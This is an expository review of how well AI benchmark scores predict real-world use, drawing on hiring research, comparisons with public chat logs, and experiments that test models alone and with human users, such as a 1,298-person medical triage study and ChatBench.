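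The best-known comparison of test performance and everyday work comes from supermarket checkouts. In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli studied samples of 635 and 735 cashiers. The checkout equipment recorded how fast each cashier worked during ordinary shifts. The researchers also timed the cashiers on a standard set of groceries and asked them to do their best. The two speeds were only weakly related, so a manager who hired the fastest people in the timed test would often have missed the people who were fastest during ordinary shifts.

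Later studies found a closer but still loose relationship between typical and maximum performance. The meta-analysis *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012) put the correlation at 0.42. Ability was more strongly related to maximum than to typical performance, which makes sense if everyday work also depends on how hard people choose to try.

This explanation doesn't apply directly to language models, which don't get bored, but developers also tend to test models at their best. Besides tuning prompts, they may allow extra reasoning time, or give a model several attempts and count the task as solved if any attempt works. Users mostly type a question once, in their own words, and accept the first answer.

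In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured one part of this difference. Their benchmark has 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. The researchers, who work at Google, tested 18 models from leading companies. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related questions, the same five averaged 86%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

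Some of that drop is expected from repeated attempts alone. A model that gets each question right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right 89% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who depends on every answer, for instance in an automated process that nobody checks.

The stricter measure also separates models that score about the same on the ordinary one. The five best models were about 2 points apart on single tries, which would give a buyer almost no basis for choosing among them, but their consistency ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

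The exam doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because each original question was included only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, so a customer who sends only text would probably see fewer failures of this kind.

Agents show a similar pattern over longer tasks. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that agents able to solve a task often do not solve it consistently. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little, and barely on open-ended tasks.

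### Matching the test to the work

It seems natural to build a test from the job in which it is meant to predict performance. Psychologists distinguish between *samples* and *signs*. A sample has the applicant do some of the work, or describe having done it, as when an interviewer asks a nurse about a time when a patient refused treatment. A sign measures a general quality that should matter in the job, such as reasoning ability or conscientiousness. If a buyer wants an AI model for tax letters, requests from past customers, with their missing facts and odd wording, are a sample, while a test of olympiad mathematics is a sign.

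Sackett and colleagues find that job-specific hiring methods tend to predict performance better than measures of general qualities. Their five best methods are all job-specific after a later adjustment for *assessment centres*, in which candidates work through simulated management tasks.

Work samples have a modest advantage over ability tests. Their validity is 0.33, against 0.31 for ability tests in the older data and 0.22 in the newer data. By the pairwise formula, an employer would pick the better of two workers 61% of the time with a work sample and 57% to 60% of the time with an ability test. Work samples also cost more to build, and employers can't use them for people who will learn the job after they are hired. A general test may likewise be the only practical choice for an AI developer whose model will have thousands of uses, many of them unknown at launch.

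A work sample can use realistic tasks and still measure only maximum performance. The cashier study timed cashiers on the groceries they handle at work, but the test did not show how they worked on a normal shift.

### Choosing what counts as good work

The studies above mostly use supervisors' ratings of overall performance as the criterion, the outcome the test is meant to predict. Reports often don't explain what the supervisors were rating. One supervisor may consider only output, while another also counts helping colleagues or turning up on time.

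The choice of performance measure changes which hiring test looks good. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, note that general mental ability predicts people's skill at aiming and firing a handgun better than it predicts their supervisors' overall ratings. They take this as a reason to doubt the ratings. Sackett and colleagues accept that supervisors' ratings may leave out important parts of a job, and that researchers know little about what the ratings measure. But most of what the field knows about hiring tests comes from studies that used these ratings.

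One answer is to analyze each outcome separately. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) used 630 samples to study how well the same ability test predicts supervisors' ratings, production records, work samples, instructors' ratings and grades. An employer can then look up the outcome it cares about, but somebody still has to choose that outcome on grounds other than the correlations.

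Unreliable performance ratings also make it harder to estimate how well a hiring test predicts work. Sackett and colleagues first estimated the validity of assessment centres at 0.29, assuming that performance ratings had a reliability of 0.60. When other researchers found that ratings of managers had a reliability of only 0.46, the estimate rose to 0.33 without any new evidence about the assessment centres themselves.

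AI developers face both difficulties. The tax assistant's customers might give high ratings to confident letters that the tax office then rejects, so a test that accurately predicted ratings could favour the wrong model. Expert judgement is also an imperfect standard. METR found that maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged.

### A proposal to rank AI agents by predictive validity

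In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) want to bring this thinking into AI evaluation. They work on agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers and pumps. Leaderboards normally rank agents by their average score on a fixed set of tasks. The paper proposes ranking them by predictive validity, which it defines as the correlation between agents' ranks on the leaderboard's tasks and their ranks on other tasks.

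The outside tasks would be of three kinds, each further from the original set. The first are similar tasks that the organisers held back. The second are tasks on a different type of machine, to see whether a ranking on chillers holds for pumps. The third and hardest are the original tasks with new wording, renamed equipment or irrelevant details added.

Their main evidence is a competition that 149 teams entered. For planning, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 across the 20 teams compared. For carrying out tasks, it was −0.13 across 13 teams, but the plausible range ran from −0.64 to 0.45, so the two rankings could be anything from strongly opposed to moderately similar. Many of the 20 planning teams were also tied on the public leaderboard, which had only eight different scores among them. Some of the differences between the rankings may therefore have arisen because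 the public test could no longer distinguish between good entries.

In a related benchmark for predicting machine faults, agents passed 84% of the time on bearings but only 43% on the same kind of task for motors. When the researchers replaced precise questions with vague ones, like those an equipment operator might ask, success fell from 81% to 49%. A company whose operators write vague requests would learn little from the 81% figure.

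The proposal has a conceptual problem because predictive validity is a correlation that describes how well a test works across a group of agents, so a single agent can't have high or low predictive validity. The paper's draft ranking formula instead starts with an agent's average score and subtracts penalties if the agent's rank changes between sets of tasks or its scores vary widely. That rewards steadiness, which is useful, but psychologists wouldn't call it predictive validity.

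Patel and colleagues have not yet tested the idea, but they say what results would refute it. For example, if rankings on the original and outside tasks mostly correlated at 0.85 or above, ordinary leaderboards would be good enough. A larger limitation is that all the outside tasks are still part of the benchmark. The paper has no data from a working plant, such as how often operators overrule the agent. Similarly, an employer who checked one hiring test against another would have no data on job performance.

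### How AI models differ from job applicants

Hiring researchers can study tens of thousands of people, while AI researchers have perhaps a few dozen serious models. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.42 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.79. The real uncertainty is larger, because the usual calculation treats each model as independent, but many models come from the same few companies and are trained on much of the same text.

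Models also change faster than anyone can validate a test on them. A study that follows employees for a year can still be useful to the employer afterwards. By the time a similar study of AI models is finished, developers may have replaced all of them, leaving it unclear whether the relationship between score and use holds for their successors. Hiring estimates seem to become outdated over decades as education and work change, and estimates for AI are unlikely to last that long.

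An applicant who studies for a job-knowledge test usually learns something that the job requires, and Sackett and colleagues count this in favour of such tests. But a model trained on a benchmark's questions can memorise the answers without learning anything that helps a user. Developers may also train on questions that are only similar to the benchmark's, which does less harm when those questions resemble real requests than when they don't.

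AI models are easier to study than job applicants in one way, because a developer can run a rejected model on the same customer requests as the chosen one and compare the results. An employer almost never finds out how rejected applicants would have done, which causes range restriction. The developer's advantage disappears when the outcome also depends on the user, because developers then need experiments with people to measure the correlation between a model's accuracy alone and its users' accuracy.

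Finally, a correlation measures how well a test orders models, but not how closely its scores match their success rates in use. If every model succeeded 30 percentage points less often in use than on the test, the correlation would still be 1. A developer could use that test to choose the best of several models, but not to decide whether even the best one is fit to release. That decision requires a forecast of the actual success rate in use. Some developers now attempt similar forecasts for rates of misbehaviour.

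## Comparisons of test questions with what users ask

Checking a benchmark against outcomes takes months and requires data that few researchers have. Researchers can check its content validity more quickly by comparing its questions with what people ask. They sort the test questions and a sample of real requests into the same categories, then compare each category's share of the two sets.

### How the comparison works

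Suppose a chatbot's users ask for facts, advice and help with writing. The developers' test includes all three, but in different proportions.

| Kind of request | Share of test | Share of real requests | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 60% | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Advice | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Writing | 10% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Overall, on the test | | | 77% | 76% |
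| Overall, in use | | | 62% | 72% |

The models are nearly tied on the test, but users would do much better with Model B. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) calls this a *measure mismatch*. The paper is about easy and hard questions, but the same arithmetic applies to kinds of request. It also describes *coverage gaps*, where a benchmark has few or no questions of some kind, so a model can get better at that kind without its score changing much. A developer can correct a mismatch by reweighting the results but needs new questions to fill a gap.

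A common summary of how well two sets of shares match is *cosine similarity*. To calculate it, multiply the two shares in each category and add up the results. Then divide by the "length" of each list of shares, which is the square root of the sum of its squares. For the table above:

(0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (√(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) × √(0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4²)) = 0.28 ÷ (0.678 × 0.6) ≈ 0.69

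The result is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the lists have no category in common. Large categories affect it most. If 50% of requests were for facts, 45% for advice and 5% for writing, a test split evenly between facts and advice would score above 0.99, even though it had no writing tasks.

### Public chat logs and who is missing from them

AI companies rarely publish their users' conversations, so outside researchers rely heavily on two public collections. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses, collected between April 2023 and May 2024. People got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats. They needed no account, but they had to consent twice. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains another million conversations, with 25 models, collected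 between April and August 2023 on a free website where people could talk to one model or compare two side by side.

Neither group of users resembles the general public. WildChat ran on Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers, and Zhao and colleagues think most of its users probably had some connection with IT. Anonymity may also have attracted people with requests they wouldn't make under their own name. At least one of two automated filters flagged about 10% of users' messages as toxic. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that some users may have had low incomes or lived where ChatGPT was banned. About a quarter of the IP addresses were in Russia or China.

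Zheng and colleagues say most of their users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. Some prompts follow identical templates, so people may have submitted them in bulk with scripts. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models. A researcher who compares a benchmark with these conversations is therefore partly comparing it with other people's informal tests.

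The two logs also differ. Zhao and colleagues classified 1,000 WildChat conversations and found that 62% were for help with writing and 7% for coding. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, most questions were about coding and software. The classification methods differed, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. *WildVis* (2024), which maps both logs, shows a cluster of requests for Midjourney (image generator) prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A benchmark that matches one log well could therefore match the other badly.

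Both logs are also old. A larger version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024, because the later data has huge spikes of traffic that mostly isn't conversation. Researchers still use WildChat widely, including to forecast how new models will behave.

### A study of questions about climate change

In *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) used eight main datasets to compare a benchmark with users' requests about climate change.

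| Dataset | Contents | Items |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Users' climate requests | 1,706 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users' climate requests | 1,331 |
| ClimateQ&A | Questions from the French public to a climate chatbot | 3,033 |
| Reddit | Questions in four climate forums | 1,023 |
| ClimaQA-Gold | Test questions annotated by experts | 540 |
| ClimaQA-Silver | Synthetic test questions | 2,543 |
| SciDCC | Climate news articles | 7,476 |
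| IPCC reports | Paragraphs from the UN climate panel's sixth assessment | 18,889 |

The researchers kept only the first message of each conversation from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. A language model then labelled every item by *topic* (25 options, such as energy transition), *intent* (38, such as looking up a fact) and expected *form* of answer (38, such as a list). An item could have up to three labels of each type, ranked by relevance, with higher-ranked labels given more weight. When there were three, the weights were 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

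The three sets of chatbot requests covered very similar topics, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.98. This is some reassurance about the logs, since the French users of a climate chatbot and the hobbyists on LMSYS are quite different people. The tasks users wanted done varied more than the topics. Looking up facts made up about 24% of the weight in ClimateQ&A, a higher share than in the other sets, while users of the general chatbots more often wanted something written.

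The test questions were much narrower than users' questions. The share about atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher than among users, and almost none were about climate policy or the energy transition. Fact lookup made up 60% of the test's intents, roughly 40 points more than among users, who more often wanted general advice or help with writing. The test mostly called for a short answer or a choice from a list, while users' requests usually called for paragraphs or itemised lists. These differences in intent and form remained when Liu and colleagues compared only questions about atmospheric science, so the test's focus on that topic doesn't fully explain them.

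However, the study's benchmark group is a single family of tests, ClimaQA. Language models generated its graduate-level questions from textbooks, and 82% of them come from the synthetic set, Silver. Silver and the other set, Gold, have nearly identical distributions, as expected, since both were made the same way. So the study shows a large mismatch for ClimaQA but can't support its conclusion about climate benchmarks in general. A test of graduate-level science also doesn't have to resemble the public's questions, unless someone uses it to choose a chatbot for the public.

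Liu and colleagues suggest drawing test questions from the IPCC reports, whose topics have a similarity of 0.82 to 0.86 with the three sets of chatbot requests. This would improve the choice of topics, but a test writer could still turn every paragraph into a factual question.

### Benchmarks and everyday work

Miller and Tang (2025) made a broader comparison in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*. They started with a study of more than 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, chose job tasks that ChatGPT was expected to speed up greatly, and sorted these into six abilities. They then compared the abilities with data on more than four million Claude prompts that Anthropic had matched to a US list of job tasks. The 100 most common tasks accounted for just over half of the prompts, and each task fitted at least one ability. Finally, they looked for benchmarks of each ability,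 first among about 20 that leading developers used and then more widely.

| Ability | Share of prompts for the top 100 tasks | Benchmark found |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Yes, used by developers |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None |
| Generating content | 25.5% | Yes, after a wider search |
| Finding information | 16.6% | Yes, used by developers |
| Summarising | 16.6% | Yes, used by developers |
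| Structuring data | 4.0% | None |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a task can involve several abilities. This overlap makes the gap for reviewing work look larger than it is. Miller and Tang count correcting errors in existing software as both technical assistance and reviewing work, and coding benchmarks do test that. The gap is more convincing for tasks such as checking a report for tone and clarity, but Miller and Tang don't give a separate figure for those.

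The worker study also contributes less than its size suggests. The original researchers used GPT-3.5, with human checks, to rate how much time ChatGPT would save on each task. The six abilities therefore reflect what a model seemed able to speed up rather than uses the workers reported. Miller and Tang themselves judged how well the tasks fit the abilities, and they wrote the example prompts instead of reading real ones. Their preferred test of summarising measures whether a model can retrieve planted passages from a long text, which is not really what someone wants when they ask for a summary of a report.

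They acknowledge that programmers probably dominate the prompts. Nearly two-thirds of the high-use prompts involved technical assistance, although a survey they cite found that 88% of people who use AI at work have non-technical jobs. One programmer may send dozens of prompts in an afternoon, so counting prompts can give a very different estimate of demand than counting people.

### What benchmark designs have in common

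Reviews of many benchmarks show how their creators choose questions, but not how well those questions match users' requests. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined set of possible tasks. Without a defined set, it is hard to say what a benchmark's mix of questions should represent. In 31.2% of the articles, the benchmark was compared with a more realistic setting. The review covers conference papers up to 2024.

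*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) covers a larger and newer collection. Wang used a language model to screen and label preprints from January 2022 to August 2026, and found 14,767 that introduced or updated a benchmark. Between the first eight months of 2024 and the same months of 2026, the share that tested agents rose from 9.0% to 28.3%, and the share with some interaction rose from 9.5% to 28.2%. The shares for medicine, finance and engineering also grew. So the complaint that benchmarks are mostly exam questions is less true than it was when Miller and Tang wrote.

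Developers and researchers also use models to build and grade these tests. About half of the 2026 papers included material generated by a model. Language models did at least some of the scoring in 40.3% of papers, up from 25.8% in 2024, while the share with human judges fell from 9.8% to 4.7%. Wang warns that models might reproduce one another's blind spots. Human-written or recorded material still appeared in 79% of papers, but this category includes questions that researchers wrote, so the figure doesn't show how many tests were based on users' requests. Wang confirmed that 99 of 100 sampled papers belonged in the collection but did not measure how accurate the labels were, so small changes in the shares may mean little.

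Using real requests doesn't guarantee that a test measures what matters to users. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had two trained coders examine 16 benchmarks for eight features of interaction, such as clarifying a vague request. None scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by showing its sources or stating its uncertainty. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, got at least partial credit on four features. Arena-Hard got credit on only one, even though its makers filtered its prompts from Chatbot Arena's, because its scoring and format are different.

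The eight features come from earlier research on how people work with AI, not from a count of what users ask for, so the audit can't show how much users would value them. In a second study, Vishwarupe and colleagues coded 180 transcripts from three models under four sets of instructions. An instruction to help users verify answers raised one model's score to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on another's. A company that tests a model without adding its own instructions could easily misjudge how much they will help.

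### What people use chatbots for

AI companies have far more usage data than the public logs contain. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up three-quarters of conversations in mid-2025, and that coding was a niche use. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* puts practical guidance at 28.3%, and reports that non-work use grew from about half of conversations in June 2024 to 73% a year later. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that tutoring alone made up roughly 10% of messages. This is in tension with the claim in the University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* that few users ever ask for help with high school mathematics. Some exam questions in benchmarks may therefore be closer to real use than critics assume.

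Claude's users, by contrast, still used it most often for coding in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) instead classifies conversations by what Claude produced, and its main figures exclude Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Explanations were the most common output at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work accounted for about a sixth.

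The mix of requests changes over time, even for one product. Personal use of Claude rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A developer who based a test on a week of requests from May would include far too few tax questions to reflect use in April.

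These figures leave out a growing part of AI use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which samples messages up to September 2026, excludes business accounts and the coding tool Codex, so OpenAI says it probably under-represents business and technical uses. Anthropic says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more sessions are now long tasks that Claude carries out as an agent. The median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. A test built from chats would therefore include corrections and clarifications that the agent's user doesn't provide.

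### Common requests are not always the important ones

Matching a test to the most common requests could make it worse at finding serious failures. If 1% of requests concern urgent medical symptoms, a 500-question test with the same proportions has only five questions about them. A model that answers 70% of these questions well could easily get the same score on those five as one that answers 90% well. A developer can avoid this by asking 100 medical questions, then giving them a weight of 1% when estimating overall success. The separate medical score would show whether the model is good enough for those users.

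Tests of harmful requests are deliberately unlike ordinary use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two such tests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On one measure of text similarity, prompts within the tests scored 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with users' requests. The paper therefore cautions against assuming that a clean result on the tests will hold in use. It accepts that the tests might still resemble real attacks. According to the paper, checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and no public one is known.

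How common a task appears also depends on whether one counts conversations or text. In work conversations with Claude, building an app uses more than three times as much text as the median conversation, including the model's internal reasoning, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as much as the median. An app therefore counts the same as an explanation when measured by conversations, but roughly 15 times as much when measured by text. Neither method measures how much the user cared about the result.

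### People only ask for what they think AI can do

Chat logs also omit requests that people never made because they assumed the AI would fail. After OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). People presumably wanted images before then, but a test matched to the previous year's messages would have given those requests little weight.

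The mix of users also changes over time. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes early adopters as favouring a few valuable uses, such as coding, and later ones as bringing a much wider range of tasks. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude's traffic in three months. Logs from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to what people who started using AI this year want from it.

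Liu and colleagues' Reddit data offers a partial check, because people asking other people aren't limited by what they expect of a chatbot. Topics on Reddit were similar to those in the chatbot datasets, with cosine similarities of at least 0.85, so low expectations of AI don't seem to have kept whole climate topics out of the logs. But forums also miss some kinds of request, since few people would ask strangers to draft a long letter.

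A log also records what users typed, which may differ from what they wanted. Zhao and colleagues note that people's prompts are often too vague to satisfy in one exchange, and 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn. A label based on the first message can miss what the user turned out to want. Researchers can ask users about this directly in interviews.

### Whether better coverage means better predictions

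These comparisons can show that a test leaves out or underweights something users ask for. None of them measures whether a test with better coverage more accurately predicts how well people do with a model.

A narrow test can still rank models correctly if models that are better at one kind of task tend to be better at the others, although its forecast of the success rate may be far off. In the example with Models A and B, the mix of questions mattered because each model was better at something. A model that was better at facts, advice and writing would have won under any mix. Better coverage might also help only modestly, as work samples do in hiring.

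Researchers could test whether the mix of questions matters by writing two versions of a benchmark, one with the developers' mix and one with the users'. They would score the same models on both and see which scores better matched how often each model's users got what they wanted. Chat logs can supply the questions, but they rarely record what happened after the conversation ended.

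## Experiments that test a model alone and with users

When researchers set the task themselves, they can find out whether people got what they needed. They give a model some problems and score its answers, then give the same problems to people who can consult the same model. Because the scoring rule is also the same, any difference in the scores, apart from chance, comes from adding a person.

A company that compares a benchmark with its live product can't separate the causes of a lower score as well as an experiment can. If the tax assistant scores 90% before launch and 60% afterwards, customers may be asking harder questions, leaving out facts or ignoring good advice. An experiment rules out the first explanation. The better experiments also include people who work without the model, because a model that is less accurate with users may still leave them better off than they would be without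 it.

### A medical experiment with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten cases that someone might face at home, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each case until they all agreed on the best course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

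The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant read up to two cases that described them as the patient, then chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming at least one condition from the doctors' list counted as correct.

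When the models received the full text of a case, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course about as often as the chatbot users but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

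Later papers tend to quote the 60-point drop in identifying conditions, but a patient's care depends more on going to the right place. The drop on that measure was about 12 points, and for Llama 3 it was small enough to be due to chance. Even so, chatbot users chose no better than people with a search engine, whereas a company that had tested only the models would have expected them to choose better.

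### Where the correct answers were lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, so readers can trace a correct answer from the model to the user.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Average number of relevant conditions in users' final answers (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

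On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included one. More of the loss therefore happened after the model had suggested a relevant condition than before.

The earlier losses often began when users left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person with the gallstones case never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Like the customers with tacit needs in software interviews, patients may not know which details matter, so doctors ask for them.

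Some replies were also wrong or too narrow. Two people with the brain-bleed case told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o identified the emergency for the one who added that the headache had come on suddenly, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Asking the second person how the headache started might have revealed the emergency. In another conversation, the model focused on a passing mention of Saudi Arabia, which had little to do with the case. Twice, a model started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user gave more details.

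Finally, users were bad at choosing among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had chosen at random. When asked to justify their choices, two users gave answers that suggested they had treated the model like a person, and one said that it "seemed pretty confident". A test that gives full marks whenever the right condition appears in a reply would not detect this problem.

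Thirty conversations are enough to identify kinds of failure but too few to estimate how common each is. The models' ranking also changed between stages. Llama 3 did best alone, Command R+ most often mentioned a relevant condition to users, and GPT-4o's users named the largest number of relevant conditions. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, but they give a buyer little reason to choose the model that scored best alone.

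### Medical exam questions as a forecast

Bean and colleagues then checked whether MedQA, a standard benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, could have predicted the results. They selected 236 questions that mentioned a relevant condition from one of the ten cases, and compared each model's score on them with its users' results on the matching case.

The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark on the exam questions. Their scores were higher than users' accuracy on the conditions in all 30 comparisons, and on the course of action in 26. In several comparisons, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the case right. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, so they could not be used to predict which cases would go badly.

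The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the difference in level. Some cases had very few matching exam questions. Tinnitus had six, so each question moved the score by 17 percentage points, and scores that noisy would correlate poorly with almost anything. The exam questions also differed from the cases in content as well as format. A cleaner comparison would use the same questions for the model and its users.

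### Turning a benchmark into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested models alone and with users on 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The questions covered mathematics at three levels, physics and moral reasoning. Online workers answered some questions alone and others after chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. About half the workers had to try each question themselves before they could use the chatbot. All workers wrote their messages in their own words and earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer. The dataset has 7,336 conversations.

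For each question, the researchers compared how often the model was right alone, over 50 attempts, with how often its users were right. The correlation was 0.45 for people who went straight to the chatbot and 0.46 for those who first tried the question on their own. Each question had only a few users, so the accuracy figures are noisy, but Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation could still have reached 0.88 to 0.94 despite the noise. The model's accuracy alone correlated even less with how much it improved people's answers, at about 0.26.

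These correlations are across questions, whereas hiring researchers correlate scores across people. Correlations across questions measure how well a benchmark identifies the questions that users will struggle with. The experiment included only two models, so it can't give a useful correlation across models.

Part of the mismatch came from the answer format. When the researchers required the model to answer with a single letter, as many benchmarks do, its accuracy differed from its users' by an average of 21 percentage points across the ten pairings of model and subject. When they let the model reply freely and extracted its answer afterwards, which developers can do without recruiting anyone, the difference fell to 10 points.

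Only 34% of the conversations resembled the benchmark. A conversation counted if the user began with a near-exact version of the question, the model answered it, and the user submitted that answer. Many users asked something related but different, and some left out a fact needed to solve a mathematics problem. Others rejected the model's answer. A language model sorted the conversations, so the 34% is an estimate.

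### Why the gap between two models shrank

GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points on average when the models worked alone and answered freely. When people used the models, the gap was 9 points for those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points for those who tried the question themselves first.

Users were less accurate than GPT-4o alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. GPT-4o was usually right when it saw the whole question, so incomplete or ambiguous messages from users could turn many right answers into wrong ones. Llama made more mistakes, and its users caught some of them. They were less accurate than Llama alone on 39% of questions and more accurate on 44%. The gap between users and the model alone was smallest for people who had already worked out an answer, possibly because they were better able to notice a bad one.

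A company choosing between these models might pay a lot for a 25-point improvement and much less for a 5-point one. It might even prefer the smaller model if that one can run cheaply on a phone.

Chang and colleagues also looked at conversations in which the user got a question wrong that the model always got right alone. In more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, the model gave the correct answer in only 36%, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in the rest. Unlike in the medical experiment, then, most of these users never received a correct answer to accept or reject. One plausible reason for the difference is that a mathematics problem has one answer, which the user can match to an option on the screen, while a conversation about symptoms tends to produce several possibilities.

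People can do better with a chatbot than on their own, even if the chatbot is more accurate without them. Among participants who tried each question first, AI help corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who got half the questions right alone would get 72% right with help (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 54%).

### Old models, acted-out cases and fixed answers

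All of these models are old and far less capable than current ones. Bean's team collected its data between August and October 2024. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the medical experiment with human participants and the leading models of 2026, so the size of today's gap is unknown. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tests whether newer models ask key questions before giving advice and whether they correct unsafe plans, but it does so without human users.

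The closest follow-up with people suggests that developers can recover some of the missing information. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who had described their own symptoms, to five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The others asked follow-up questions or kept the conversation going for a minimum number of turns, and their diagnoses were on average about 28% more accurate. The researchers judged accuracy against diagnoses that some participants later reported receiving from a clinician. They scored the chatbot's list of possible conditions, not what people decided to do, so the study can't show whether users would choose well from the list. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is also well behind the best models.

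Better models will probably reduce the losses from missing facts and poor replies, since they can ask better questions and make fewer mistakes. They are less certain to help a user choose between two plausible suggestions, unless they also learn to recommend one clearly.

Bean's participants were also pretending to be ill. A real patient can answer a question that the script doesn't cover, and has more reason to decide carefully. But the script gave participants all the relevant symptoms in plain language, which real patients have to notice and describe for themselves. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) studied 15 people who used chatbots for health information, and six worried that they might leave out something important. Trials with real patients are the better test, but acting can't easily explain why the chatbot groups did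 no better than the control group, who acted out the same cases.

The scoring rule is a bigger problem for the 60-point drop. Users named 1.33 conditions on average. If the models named more than that when working alone, they had more chances to match the doctors' list. Someone might also understand that a headache is an emergency without being able to name the cause. Both are reasons to give more weight to the course of action, where the drop was about 12 points and the doctors had agreed on a single answer. Spelling and wording are not the main problem, because a computer program matched users' answers to the list and a manual check of 200 answers found only two wrongly rejected and two wrongly accepted.

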